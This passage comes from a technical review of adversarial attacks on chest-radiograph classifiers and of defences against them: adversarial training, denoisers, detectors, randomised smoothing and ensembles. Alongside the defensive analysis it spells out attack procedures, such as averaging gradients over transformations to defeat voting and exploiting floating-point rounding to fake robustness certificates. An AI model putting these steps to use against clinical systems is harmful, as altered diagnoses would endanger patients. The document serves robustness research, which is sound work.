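| PGD | 0.4959 | 0.5118 | 0.5329 | 0.5769 | 0.5985 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.5080 | 0.5120 | 0.5247 | 0.5749 | 0.5991 |
| Diffusion | 0.4441 | 0.4578 | 0.4646 | 0.4937 | 0.5362 |

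Under the diffusion attack, blur recovered 4% of the lost AUROC and JPEG compression recovered 6%. The two versions of adversarial training recovered 14% and 26%, but even with the more effective one, the classifier did only slightly better than guessing.

Pal and colleagues conclude that simple preprocessing is unlikely to be enough. They are probably right, especially since they apparently didn't recompute any attack through the filters, and an attacker who knew about the filters should do at least as well. It is unclear from the table why blur did so little even against FGSM, whose noise is the sort that blurring removes. The noise may have been strong enough to survive, or the blur may have reduced accuracy about as much as it restored it. An AUROC for clean blurred images would show which, but the paper gives no clean score for any of the defences.

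### When the clinician's reading changes too

A generator can add or remove signs of disease in an image. If it removes an effusion and the classifier then reports no effusion, the classifier is right. Pal and colleagues therefore argue that a convincing attack should change the classifier's answer without changing a clinician's reading. In their check, the reading was unchanged for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images. The paper's results section discusses only the atelectasis figure.

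By their own standard, the other 26.2% of the multi-disease images aren't adversarial examples, or at least nobody has shown that they are. The generator may have altered the signs of disease, in which case the original labels no longer fit and the AUROC of 0.4441 counts some correct answers as errors. It may also be that clinicians sometimes read the same radiograph differently a second time. Pal and colleagues don't report having anyone read the same unaltered radiograph twice, so the normal rate of changed readings is unknown.

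Despite the gap between the two tasks, the generator probably did no more damage per finding in the harder, multi-disease task, where each reading gave the clinician more chances to change something. If each of 15 findings had independently changed 4.1% of the time, the rate in the atelectasis task, only 53% of the multi-disease readings would have stayed the same. This is a rough estimate, since the findings aren't independent and the clinician may not have considered all 15.

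The most important number is the share of images on which the classifier changed its answer and the clinician did not, which can't be calculated from the two separate rates. If the attack fooled the classifier on half of the multi-disease images, for example, anywhere from 24% to 50% of those images could be genuine adversarial examples, depending on how often the classifier and the clinician changed their answers on the same image. Pal and colleagues report neither the number of images nor the number of readers, and they call for a larger study with several radiologists.

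Changed readings also affect the adversarial training, because the researchers retrained the network on generated images with the original labels. If some of those images no longer showed the labelled disease, the network was trained on incorrect labels.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for weights that make the worst loss within the budget small:

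min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of images, the training software approximates the attacker's inner maximum by running PGD against the current network. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, which is the developer's outer minimization. The software has to repeat the attack as the network changes. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

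*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) explains that adversarial training penalises steep gradients, which let tiny pixel changes add up to a new diagnosis. For small ε, the inner maximum is approximately J + ε‖∇x J‖₁, where ‖∇x J‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels. Adversarial training makes the gradient smaller, whereas JPEG compression hides it.

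The penalty usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews the explanations, including Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which a network that stops using fragile patterns also loses the correct predictions they supported. Accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation grows. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), one CIFAR-10 network trained for several budgets at once classifies 94.2% of clean photographs correctly, 89.0% at 1/255, 82.6% at 2/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. This is fairly encouraging for radiology, since Bortsova and colleagues could already see changes of 2.5 grey levels in radiographs. An attacker who needs to stay invisible may therefore be limited to the small perturbations against which adversarial training works best.

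Adversarial training works better on radiographs than Pal and colleagues' figures suggest. Rao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of clean images and PGD images with ε = 4/255. Its AUROC on clean images was 0.876, almost the same as the ordinary network's 0.878. White-box PGD reduced it to 0.807. PGD images made on the ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced it only to 0.853, as expected if the gradients aren't masked. Rao's group generated new attacks throughout training, while Pal's group describe adding generated images to a dataset and retraining, which could explain much of the difference. Attack size could also explain much of it, because Pal's group don't state the size of their pixel attacks and Rao's network lost its resistance quickly once ε passed about 0.03.

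Rao and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with pixel deflection, which kept AUROC steady at larger perturbation budgets. But they tested adversarial training alone against attacks computed on the adversarially trained network, and the combination against attacks computed on the ordinary network. The second test is easier, so the combination's apparent advantage may not be real.

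Han and colleagues tested adversarial training on a larger scale, using ResNet-50 networks and 191,027 CheXpert radiographs. They set ε = 0.005, about 1.3 grey levels if they applied it on the 0-to-1 scale they describe. Small perturbations badly misled the ordinary network but only slightly reduced the adversarially trained network's performance. The effect on clean images depended on the amount of data. Adversarial training clearly lowered AUROC on knee scans and lung CT, where they had only a few thousand images, but made less difference on CheXpert. The audit had 600 images, far fewer than even the smaller of these datasets, so adversarial training could easily have failed there for lack of data.

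Han and colleagues tried to close the remaining gap by giving the network two sets of batch normalisation settings, one for clean images and one for attacked images. They found no significant difference between this network and the ordinary one in AUROC, sensitivity or specificity. However, the CheXpert test set had only 202 radiographs and they required p < 0.001 for significance, so they could have missed a real difference. On 22,433 radiographs from another hospital system, the new network was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema) and atelectasis.

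A bigger problem is that someone has to choose between the two sets of settings, and a hospital doesn't know in advance which radiographs an intruder has altered. In Han and colleagues' analysis, the clean settings preserve accuracy and the attacked settings provide the robustness. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, likewise found that the scaling parameters in use at test time govern robustness. A fair test would fix one set and report both clean and attacked performance with it. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports that, on tissue slides, ordinary adversarial training lowered the clean AUROC for classifying kidney cancer from 0.960 to 0.954 and kept the AUROC under PGD between 0.932 and 0.951. The version with two sets had a clean AUROC of 0.946 and did no better under attack.

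Han and colleagues' most interesting result is that adversarial training produced saliency maps that pointed to disease better, as judged by radiologists. Six radiologists rated the maps for 100 radiographs from 0 (useless) to 5. The ordinary network averaged 0.57, the adversarially trained one 2.20, and the one with two sets of settings 2.69. In a separate check by one radiologist, training on random noise raised the score to only 1.14 or 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. This fits the theory of fragile features. When attacks make those features unreliable, the network seems to rely instead on patterns that radiologists recognise.

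More recent work mostly adds variations. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared seven ways of training a ResNet-18 to separate COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal in a set of 6,432 radiographs. Their method trains on attacked images and also penalises the network when its outputs differ between the clean, attacked and artificially varied versions of the same radiograph. They report that it resisted 20-step PGD better than the alternatives and kept high accuracy on clean images. They limited the training attacks to ε = 2, presumably an ℓ2 length, which is just over one grey level if spread evenly over the input. This is a mild attack, since they chose the size at which the ordinary network began to fail.

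*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) used CT images of a plastic test object rather than patients. Adversarial training cut the success rate of Carlini–Wagner attacks on the classifier from about 50% to 7% with no loss of ordinary performance. Before training, however, FGSM had succeeded up to 75% of the time, so a single-step attack had again beaten an iterative one, though possibly with larger changes to the images. The worst-case success rate after training is therefore probably higher than 7%.

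In *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, Yenumala, Zhang and Lo also report gains from adversarial training on several kinds of medical image, including chest radiographs. They tested only FGSM attacks, so the networks may still be vulnerable to PGD.

### Learned denoisers and detectors

A learned denoiser is a second network that cleans each image before the classifier reads it. Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, trained one so that a VGG-19 classifier would give similar outputs for a cleaned image and the original. Accuracy under attack rose from 8% to 82%. They call this a white-box result, but they computed the attacks on the classifier alone, so the attacker didn't know about the denoiser. When they put the same denoiser in front of a different classifier, accuracy on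 attacked images fell from 64% to 33%, and that classifier found practically no COVID-19 cases. The denoiser had apparently learned to produce images that suited VGG-19 rather than to restore the radiograph.

Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, tried a simpler denoiser on children's radiographs, again with an attacker who didn't know about it. It raised accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, but never above 49%. Even that gain is doubtful. Accuracy under attack stayed between 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes, as ε rose 400-fold from 0.001 to 0.4. The paper also reports an average recall of 33% to 38% on clean images, weighted by class size. Recall weighted this way equals accuracy, yet the paper reports a clean accuracy of 83% to 86%. Shuffling the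 images without their labels would produce similar near-chance figures even without an attack.

The evidence on attackers who do know about the denoiser comes from experiments with photographs. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences, including one that used a generative model to clean each image. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the adaptive attack reduced it to 9%.

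Detectors are meant to flag attacked images rather than repair them. Carlini and Wagner tested ten, varying what the attacker knew. One detector examined a classifier's internal activations and caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade it, the best version they could train caught 81% but also flagged 28% of clean images. At that rate, a radiology department would get false alarms on more than a quarter of its clean radiographs. An attacker who knew about the detector could fool both it and the classifier with a perturbation that was 34% larger but still invisible.

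Ashraf and colleagues list a detector that reached 97.5% accuracy on ChestX-ray14 against FGSM, PGD and two similar attacks. None of these attacks was designed to avoid detection, and neither were those used to test Ma and colleagues' detector. Ashraf and colleagues also describe an attack designed to avoid detection by disguising the traces it leaves in the network's activations. Its designers found it effective on X-rays and retinal photographs.

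## Randomised smoothing: the theorem and its reach on radiographs

A filter or denoiser that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Randomised smoothing, which classifies a radiograph by a vote over many noisy copies of it, comes with a proof that no perturbation smaller than the certified radius can change the answer, however the attacker finds it. But in published experiments on chest radiographs, that radius is small, corresponding to at most about half a grey level per pixel.

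### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose that, when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel, the original network (the base classifier) gives its most frequent answer with probability at least pA and every other answer with probability at most pB. Then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

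R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error has the same form. The estimate is only rough for an ordinary network, but the smoothed classifier's answer provably can't change within that distance.

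The proof looks for the worst network that fits the known facts. Noisy copies of the image x form a cloud around x, and noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud, moved by δ. We know only that the network answers A on a share pA of the first cloud. To lose as many votes as possible after the move, the network should answer B where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. That ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst network answers A up to a flat boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and B beyond it. After the move, A's share is

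Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more than two answers, the runner-up can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the two shares meet at the R of the theorem.

This argument holds for any network architecture and training method, and the base classifier can even be several networks voting together. But the proof also shows that R is the largest radius that pA and pB alone can guarantee, because for any longer perturbation, some network with the same pA and pB would change its answer.

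### Votes, sampling error and abstention

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so the software has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for predicting and another for certifying. Prediction classifies perhaps 100 copies and returns the leading answer if its margin over the runner-up is too large to be chance. Otherwise it abstains. Certification takes more work:

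1. Classify a small sample, such as 100 noisy copies, and note the leading answer.
2. Classify a fresh sample of 100,000 copies and count the votes for that answer.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the answer and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), treating all other answers as one rival. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs a fresh sample because using the same votes to choose the leading class and measure its lead would make the lead look too large. Step 4 uses a simpler formula that gives a smaller radius. If pA = 0.8 and no other class exceeds 0.1, the full formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.53, but the procedure reports 0.42.

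The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 samples get the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 samples the limit is 3.2σ, and with 100 it is 1.5σ.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can raise that rate with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which can't change the true majority but can make the vote so close that the software abstains. In a hospital, these abstentions would send extra radiographs to a human reader, which is safer than a wrong diagnosis but would undermine a tool meant to save time.

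### The numbers for a radiograph

For a one-channel 224 × 224 radiograph on a 0-to-1 scale, with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An ℓ∞ attack that moves all 50,176 pixels by 1/255 has an ℓ2 length of 224/255, or 0.88, so the certificate covers it. At worst, the attack lowers the leading answer's share from 99% to about 72%.

The fast gradient attack in the earlier worked example, with ε = 0.0214, has a length of 4.8. The certificate doesn't cover a perturbation that long, and more samples wouldn't help much. With 100,000 votes, R can't exceed 3.8σ, so covering 4.8 would need σ above 1.2, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Even then, practically every vote would have to agree.

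| Noise σ | R if pA = 0.99 | Change to every pixel it covers | R if all 100,000 votes agree | Change to every pixel it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7 grey levels | 0.95 | 1.1 grey levels |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.3 grey levels | 1.91 | 2.2 grey levels |
| 1.0 | 2.33 | 2.6 grey levels | 3.81 | 4.3 grey levels |
| 1.26 | 2.93 | 3.3 grey levels | 4.80 | 5.5 grey levels |

The same radius covers much larger changes if the attacker alters only part of the image. In a 50 × 50 pixel patch, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about six grey levels to every pixel.

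Most networks take three stacked copies of the radiograph. If the software adds separate noise to each copy, the attack of 1/255 has a length of 1.52, and a radius of 1.16 no longer covers it. Adding the noise once, before stacking, avoids this but makes the task harder, because the network can no longer average three separately noisy copies to cut the noise from 0.5 to 0.29.

Higher resolution doesn't solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so σ and R can grow with resolution. Doubling the height and width might allow twice the σ and so twice the radius. But it also doubles the ℓ2 norm of a fixed change to every pixel, so the largest such change that the certificate covers stays the same, or halves if σ doesn't grow.

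Smoothing adds no robustness to a linear classifier, because the smoothed version gives the same answers as the original. The theorem then gives the true distance to the boundary. In the earlier example with weights of ±0.001, the healthy patient with s = −0.5 is 0.5/0.224 = 2.23 from a false diagnosis, less than the attack's length of 4.8. Smoothing can help deep networks because averaging over noise removes small pockets of error near the image, but it can't move a broad boundary that is too close.

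### Making noisy radiographs readable

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useless if the network can't classify noisy images. With σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of the radiograph lies 112 away from the original, nearly a hundred times the certified radius of 1.16. A network trained only on clean images has had no examples like this to learn from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly for this reason.

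The usual remedy is to train the network on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues did this on ImageNet and certified 49% of test images as correct at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level σ for each radius. More noise allows certification at larger radii but lowers accuracy without an attack, which fell from 67% at the smallest radius to 44% at the largest.

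Another remedy is to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier, so the guarantee still holds, provided the software still adds fresh noise to every copy and takes a vote. The denoisers in the previous section had no such guarantee.

Diffusion models are convenient denoisers because they are trained to remove Gaussian noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the software adds the smoothing noise, finds the step in the diffusion process with the same noise level, removes the noise in one pass and classifies the result. The method needs no new training. But even with a classifier that scored 88.6% on clean ImageNet photographs, it was only 69.6% accurate at σ = 1.0 and 55.2% at σ = 1.5. The radiograph example needs a σ of just over 1.2, which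 lies between these two noise levels.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tried guiding the denoiser towards the original image over many steps, while accounting for the information that each step reveals. Their best version reached 60.0% at σ = 1.5. They acknowledge that the extra detail may be wrong. For example, a blurry dog might become a detailed cat. In radiology, a denoiser could similarly fill in normal lung where there was a nodule.

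Weak noise avoids this damage but removes less of the attack. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested diffusion denoising with the image model DINOv2 on everyday photographs, using attacks with ε = 3/255. Strong noise blocked all the attacks but cut clean classification accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6%. Weak noise left clean accuracy intact, but one attack that randomly transforms the image at each step reduced accuracy to 2.2%, even though it was computed without taking the denoiser into account. These results come from attack tests rather than certificates, but they show the same trade-off.

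### Certificates on chest radiographs

*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It uses MedCLIP, a vision-language model for X-rays that classifies an image by comparing it with a text prompt for each class. It adjusts only the prompts instead of retraining the model on noisy images. The few-shot version learns prompts in advance from 16 labelled examples of each class, with added noise. The zero-shot version learns them from the test image, by making 100 noisy copies and adjusting the prompts so that the model's average prediction becomes more confident. The full method does both.

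They tried to certify 500 test images per dataset, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The table shows the percentage of images that were both correctly classified and certified at each radius, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | COVID (2 classes), R = 0.1 | COVID, R = 0.75 | RSNA Pneumonia (3 classes), R = 0.1 | RSNA Pneumonia, R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 54.6 (66.4) | 36.0 (50.2) | 27.6 (37.6) | 1.8 (31.6) |
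| Diffusion denoiser | 37.0 (56.0) | 1.0 (44.0) | 40.0 (44.0) | 1.0 (44.0) |
| Few-shot prompts | 58.0 (66.8) | 42.8 (52.0) | 34.4 (41.4) | 23.6 (34.0) |
| Zero-shot prompts | 62.0 (62.4) | 49.8 (50.2) | 35.4 (37.0) | 33.2 (33.4) |
| Full method | 69.0 (69.4) | 52.6 (53.0) | 40.8 (42.4) | 32.0 (34.6) |

The radii are tiny. With three-channel inputs, a radius of 0.75 covers a change of about 0.49 grey levels to every pixel, and a radius of 0.1 covers about 0.07.

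The full method's results at R = 0.75 also look better than they are, because MedCLIP had probably stopped distinguishing most of the patients at that noise level. A classifier that gave the same answer to every noisy image would have the largest possible radius everywhere, and would be right for every patient who fit that answer. On balanced test sets, its certified accuracy would be 50% with two classes and 33% with three, which is about what the full method scored. The very small gap between the method's clean and certified accuracy also fits this explanation.

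The zero-shot version has a more basic problem. The theorem requires the same base classifier for the original and the attacked image, but here the prompts depend on the image. An attacked radiograph would get its own prompts, which the original's certificate doesn't cover. A valid analysis would have to count all the noisy copies used to learn the prompts. Under Shpilevskiy and colleagues' rule for combining several noisy copies of an image, 101 copies with equal noise would shrink the radius about tenfold for the same pA and pB. The few-shot version avoids this problem because its prompts are fixed in advance. Its best result is 58.0% on the two-class task, at a radius of 0.1.

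Outlining organs seems easier to certify than diagnosing disease. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, smoothed networks that mark the lungs, heart and clavicles on chest radiographs. They put a diffusion denoiser trained on everyday photographs in front of each network and took 100 noisy copies per image. Each pixel then received its own vote, with a correction for testing so many pixels at once. They measured quality with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. These are the scores for their best network, on a collection of 247 radiographs:

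| σ | R | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Pixels without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | None | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

The scores are slightly too high because they leave out pixels on which the method abstained. At 512 × 512 pixels, even the largest radius covers a change of at most a third of a grey level per pixel. With the noise added, the method still segments large organs well but misses most of the narrow clavicles. Many signs of disease are smaller and fainter than a clavicle, so the lung and heart scores are a poor guide to how well smoothing would work for diagnosis.

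SafeMed-R1, the medical question-answering system by Pramana and colleagues, combines adversarial training with randomised smoothing, but its gain of 59 percentage points under PGD comes from adversarial training alone. The paper states the smoothing theorem and gives a certification algorithm, but reports no certified accuracy or radius. Its limitations section describes certification as too computationally demanding for large vision-language models at realistic workloads. A certificate would cover only the final answer, because the noisy copies vote on that and not on the written reasoning.

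More than half of the gain from adversarial training reverses damage done by ordinary fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the model had 59.5% accuracy under attack. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its clean accuracy from 78% to about 94% but lowered its accuracy under attack to about 25%. Adversarial fine-tuning brought accuracy under attack to 84.45%.

### A bound based on the local gradient

A certificate for the answer doesn't cover the confidence that the software displays beside it. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to bound calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They sort images into bins by confidence and compute, for each bin, an upper limit on miscalibration under any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to R:

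miscalibration on clean images + allowance for sampling error + L × R.

L is meant to be the fastest rate at which confidence can change near any image in the bin. CalCErt estimates it from the length of the gradient at each original image, which takes one gradient computation and no noisy copies.

But the slope at one point doesn't limit the slope nearby, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that it can change a great deal between an image and its attacked version. A model that is almost certain of its answer can also have a gradient near zero, and the formula then allows for almost no change even if there is a steep drop nearby. Fillioux and colleagues call the gradient a first-order approximation, so the result is better described as an estimate than a certificate.

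Fillioux and colleagues tested the limit on 11 medical image datasets, with R = 0.1. For vision transformers, it held in 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled the calibration images, and in 20% to 93% on three datasets where they didn't. These results are much better than those of the two baselines, and the limit could be useful for monitoring a model. But the attacks were ordinary ones such as FGSM and PGD, and none was designed to break the limit. Fillioux and colleagues also say that the limit doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

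### The cost of thousands of runs

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, a department that takes 300 radiographs a day would need about nine hours of computing. Newer hardware would be faster, but newer models are also larger. Prediction without a certified radius takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, so a developer could certify a test set once and use only the faster prediction in the clinic. The hospital would then know what share of similar patients the certificate would cover, but not whether it covers a particular patient's radiograph.

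Three methods from 2026 try to reduce the computation that certification requires. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace sampling in image space with calculations in the much smaller space of class probabilities. They report cutting the computation per image nearly tenfold, with speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

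*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean image in a single run. It uses a separate group of images to set a safety margin, which it subtracts from the prediction. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies. The method must process about 50,000 to 100,000 images before it saves more computation than the setup used, which is realistic for a large hospital group but not for a small clinic.

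The main comparison allows a failure probability of 25%, whereas 0.1% is usual. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the images used to set the margin. Park and colleagues discuss this as a problem of changing conditions, but it matters more for security because an attacked radiograph breaks the assumption by design. The second network processes the image once, without noise, so an attacker could target it directly and make it give a wrong answer with high confidence.

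Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, handle this better. Their guarantee requires only that the original images resemble the calibration images, and it still holds if an attacker then alters the originals within the radius. Certification takes one run instead of 1,950, though choosing the answer still takes 50. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the method approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

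However, the guarantee applies only on average, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it doesn't hold separately for any class or group of patients. In that experiment, it allowed up to 5% of all images to be approved with a changed answer. Pneumonia appears in 1.2% of ChestX-ray14 images, so an attacker could change the answer on every one of them without breaking the guarantee. A clinical version would need separate calibration for each important disease, with enough cases of each.

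### When rounding breaks the proof

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits this. It takes one noisy pixel value, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and checks whether the result exactly equals the noisy value. The two are practically always equal if the pixel was 210/255 before noise was added, but rounding makes them differ more than half the time if it was 0. The standard procedure therefore certified the answer at 210/255 to a radius of 1.26, although the answer changes at 0, only 0.82 away.

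The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest developer who knew the test set in advance could use such a classifier to fake certificates.

For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, correct certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so accidental failures are probably rare. They also give a corrected procedure that adds almost no computation for images. Using it with a secret test set would remove most of the opportunity for fraud.

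### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that small changes to the image won't change the smoothed classifier's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. If the classifier misses a pneumothorax on the original radiograph, a large radius means only that it will keep missing it after small changes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the answer is both certified and correct. In the clinic, nobody yet knows the correct answer, so the software can display a radius but can't show whether the diagnosis is right.

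The hospital may also receive only the altered image. Distance is symmetric, so a certificate around that image covers the original too if the attacker's change was smaller than R, but the software can't check this without the original. A larger change may produce a wrong answer with a large certified radius.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) emphasises that the guarantee applies to perturbations of limited ℓ2 norm added to the pixels. Shifting a radiograph by one pixel looks harmless but can produce a large ℓ2 difference, and so can Pal and colleagues' diffusion attack or Finlayson and colleagues' visible patch.

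When a multi-label classifier covers 14 findings that can occur together, the software can take a separate yes-or-no vote on each, using the same noisy copies. To keep the total risk of a false certificate at 0.1%, it should allow each finding one-fourteenth of that risk, which lowers the maximum radius only slightly, from 3.8σ to 3.7σ. The certified radius for the full report is the smallest of the 14 radii, so one borderline finding can reduce it to almost zero.

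Small findings set a harder limit, which better training can't remove. On a 35 cm radiograph shrunk to 224 pixels across, a nodule 10 mm wide covers about 32 pixels. If it is 0.1 brighter than the lung around it, adding or erasing it is a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of only 0.57. A classifier with a certified radius of 1.16 for "no nodule" would provably give the same answer after someone added the nodule. If the classifier is right about both versions, their certified radii can't add up to more than 0.57. Covering a change of one grey level in every pixel takes a radius of 0.88, so no ℓ2 certificate can cover that change for both images and still let the classifier tell them apart.

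## Ensembles: voting over copies and over models

Randomised smoothing needs hundreds or thousands of runs per radiograph. An ordinary ensemble takes a vote among a handful of copies or models, which needs far less computation. Many developers already build ensembles because they improve accuracy, and *CoRPA* notes that most of the leading entries in a recent contest for chest X-ray classifiers combined several networks. But an ordinary vote has no certified radius, so how well it protects patients depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap.

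### When a majority helps

Suppose five classifiers answer a yes-or-no question, and an attack makes each of them wrong on 30% of images. The majority is wrong when at least three members are. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16.3%,

so the vote nearly halves the error rate. If all five fail on the same images, the vote is wrong on 30% of images, exactly as often as one classifier alone. Depending on the overlap, the result can be anywhere from 0% to 50%:

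| How the members' errors overlap | Images on which the vote is wrong |
|---|---|
| No image fools more than two members | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 16% |
| 20% of images fool all five, and errors on the rest are independent | 21% |
| All errors coincide | 30% |
| Half of the images fool exactly three members, and the rest fool none | 50% |

The 50% case is ideal for an attacker, because it wastes no effort on a fourth or fifth member.

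Adding members removes only independent errors. With 25 members and independent errors, the vote would be wrong on less than 2% of images. But if 20% of images fool every member, the error rate stays at 20% or higher however many members vote. Voting also increases the error rate when an attack fools each member more than half of the time. If five members are each wrong on 60% of images, independently, the majority is wrong on 68%.

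Attacks that transfer between models cause them to make errors on the same images. Networks trained on the same radiographs tend to learn the same fragile features, so their gradients point in similar directions and a perturbation that fools one often fools the others. On chest X-rays, attacks transferred best between networks with the same training data, architecture and starting weights, and many ensembles combine networks like these.

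### Voting over copies

In augmentation voting, one network classifies every copy of the image, so the votes can differ only because the copies do. Flipping the image has the same effect as mirroring the network and leaving the image alone. An attacker who expects flips and small shifts therefore needs a perturbation that works on both the network and its mirror image, even when shifted slightly.

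Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to find one. Instead of the loss on a single image, the attacker raises the average loss over random transformations t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of n transformations gives a usable estimate:

∇x E[J(θ, t(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇x J(θ, tᵢ(x), y).

For flips and shifts, the attack works like this:

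1. Make several copies of the current image, flipping and shifting each at random, as the defence would.
2. Run each copy through the network and compute the gradient of its loss.
3. Undo the flip and shift on each gradient, so that every value lines up with the original pixel it belongs to.
4. Average the gradients, use the result for an ordinary PGD step on the current image, and repeat with new copies.

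Athalye and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using random rotation, rescaling, shifts, brightness changes and noise. Over 1,000 random transformations of each photograph, the classifier correctly identified the originals 70.0% of the time and the attacked versions 0.9% of the time. In 96.4% of cases, it gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. They penalised visible changes instead of setting a fixed ε, and they note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

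Gabriel and Yusuf's audit voted over a narrow range of copies. If the shifts are whole pixels in both directions, at most 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 different copies are possible, few enough for an attacker to average over all of them. Voting's 72.7% accuracy in the audit was measured against an attack that did not average over the copies.

Flips, unlike small shifts, are also an odd choice for chest radiographs. The heart normally lies mostly on the patient's left. A left-right flip puts it on the wrong side, as in the rare condition dextrocardia, and reverses the letter that marks the side of the body. A network trained without flipped radiographs may misclassify the flipped copies even when there is no attack, which would add wrong votes.

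### Voting over models

An attacker who has every model in an ensemble can average gradients over models instead of copies. Differences between the models make this harder. Suppose there are five linear classifiers like the one in the earlier example, with the same ε but with unrelated weight signs, and the healthy patient scores −0.5 on all five.

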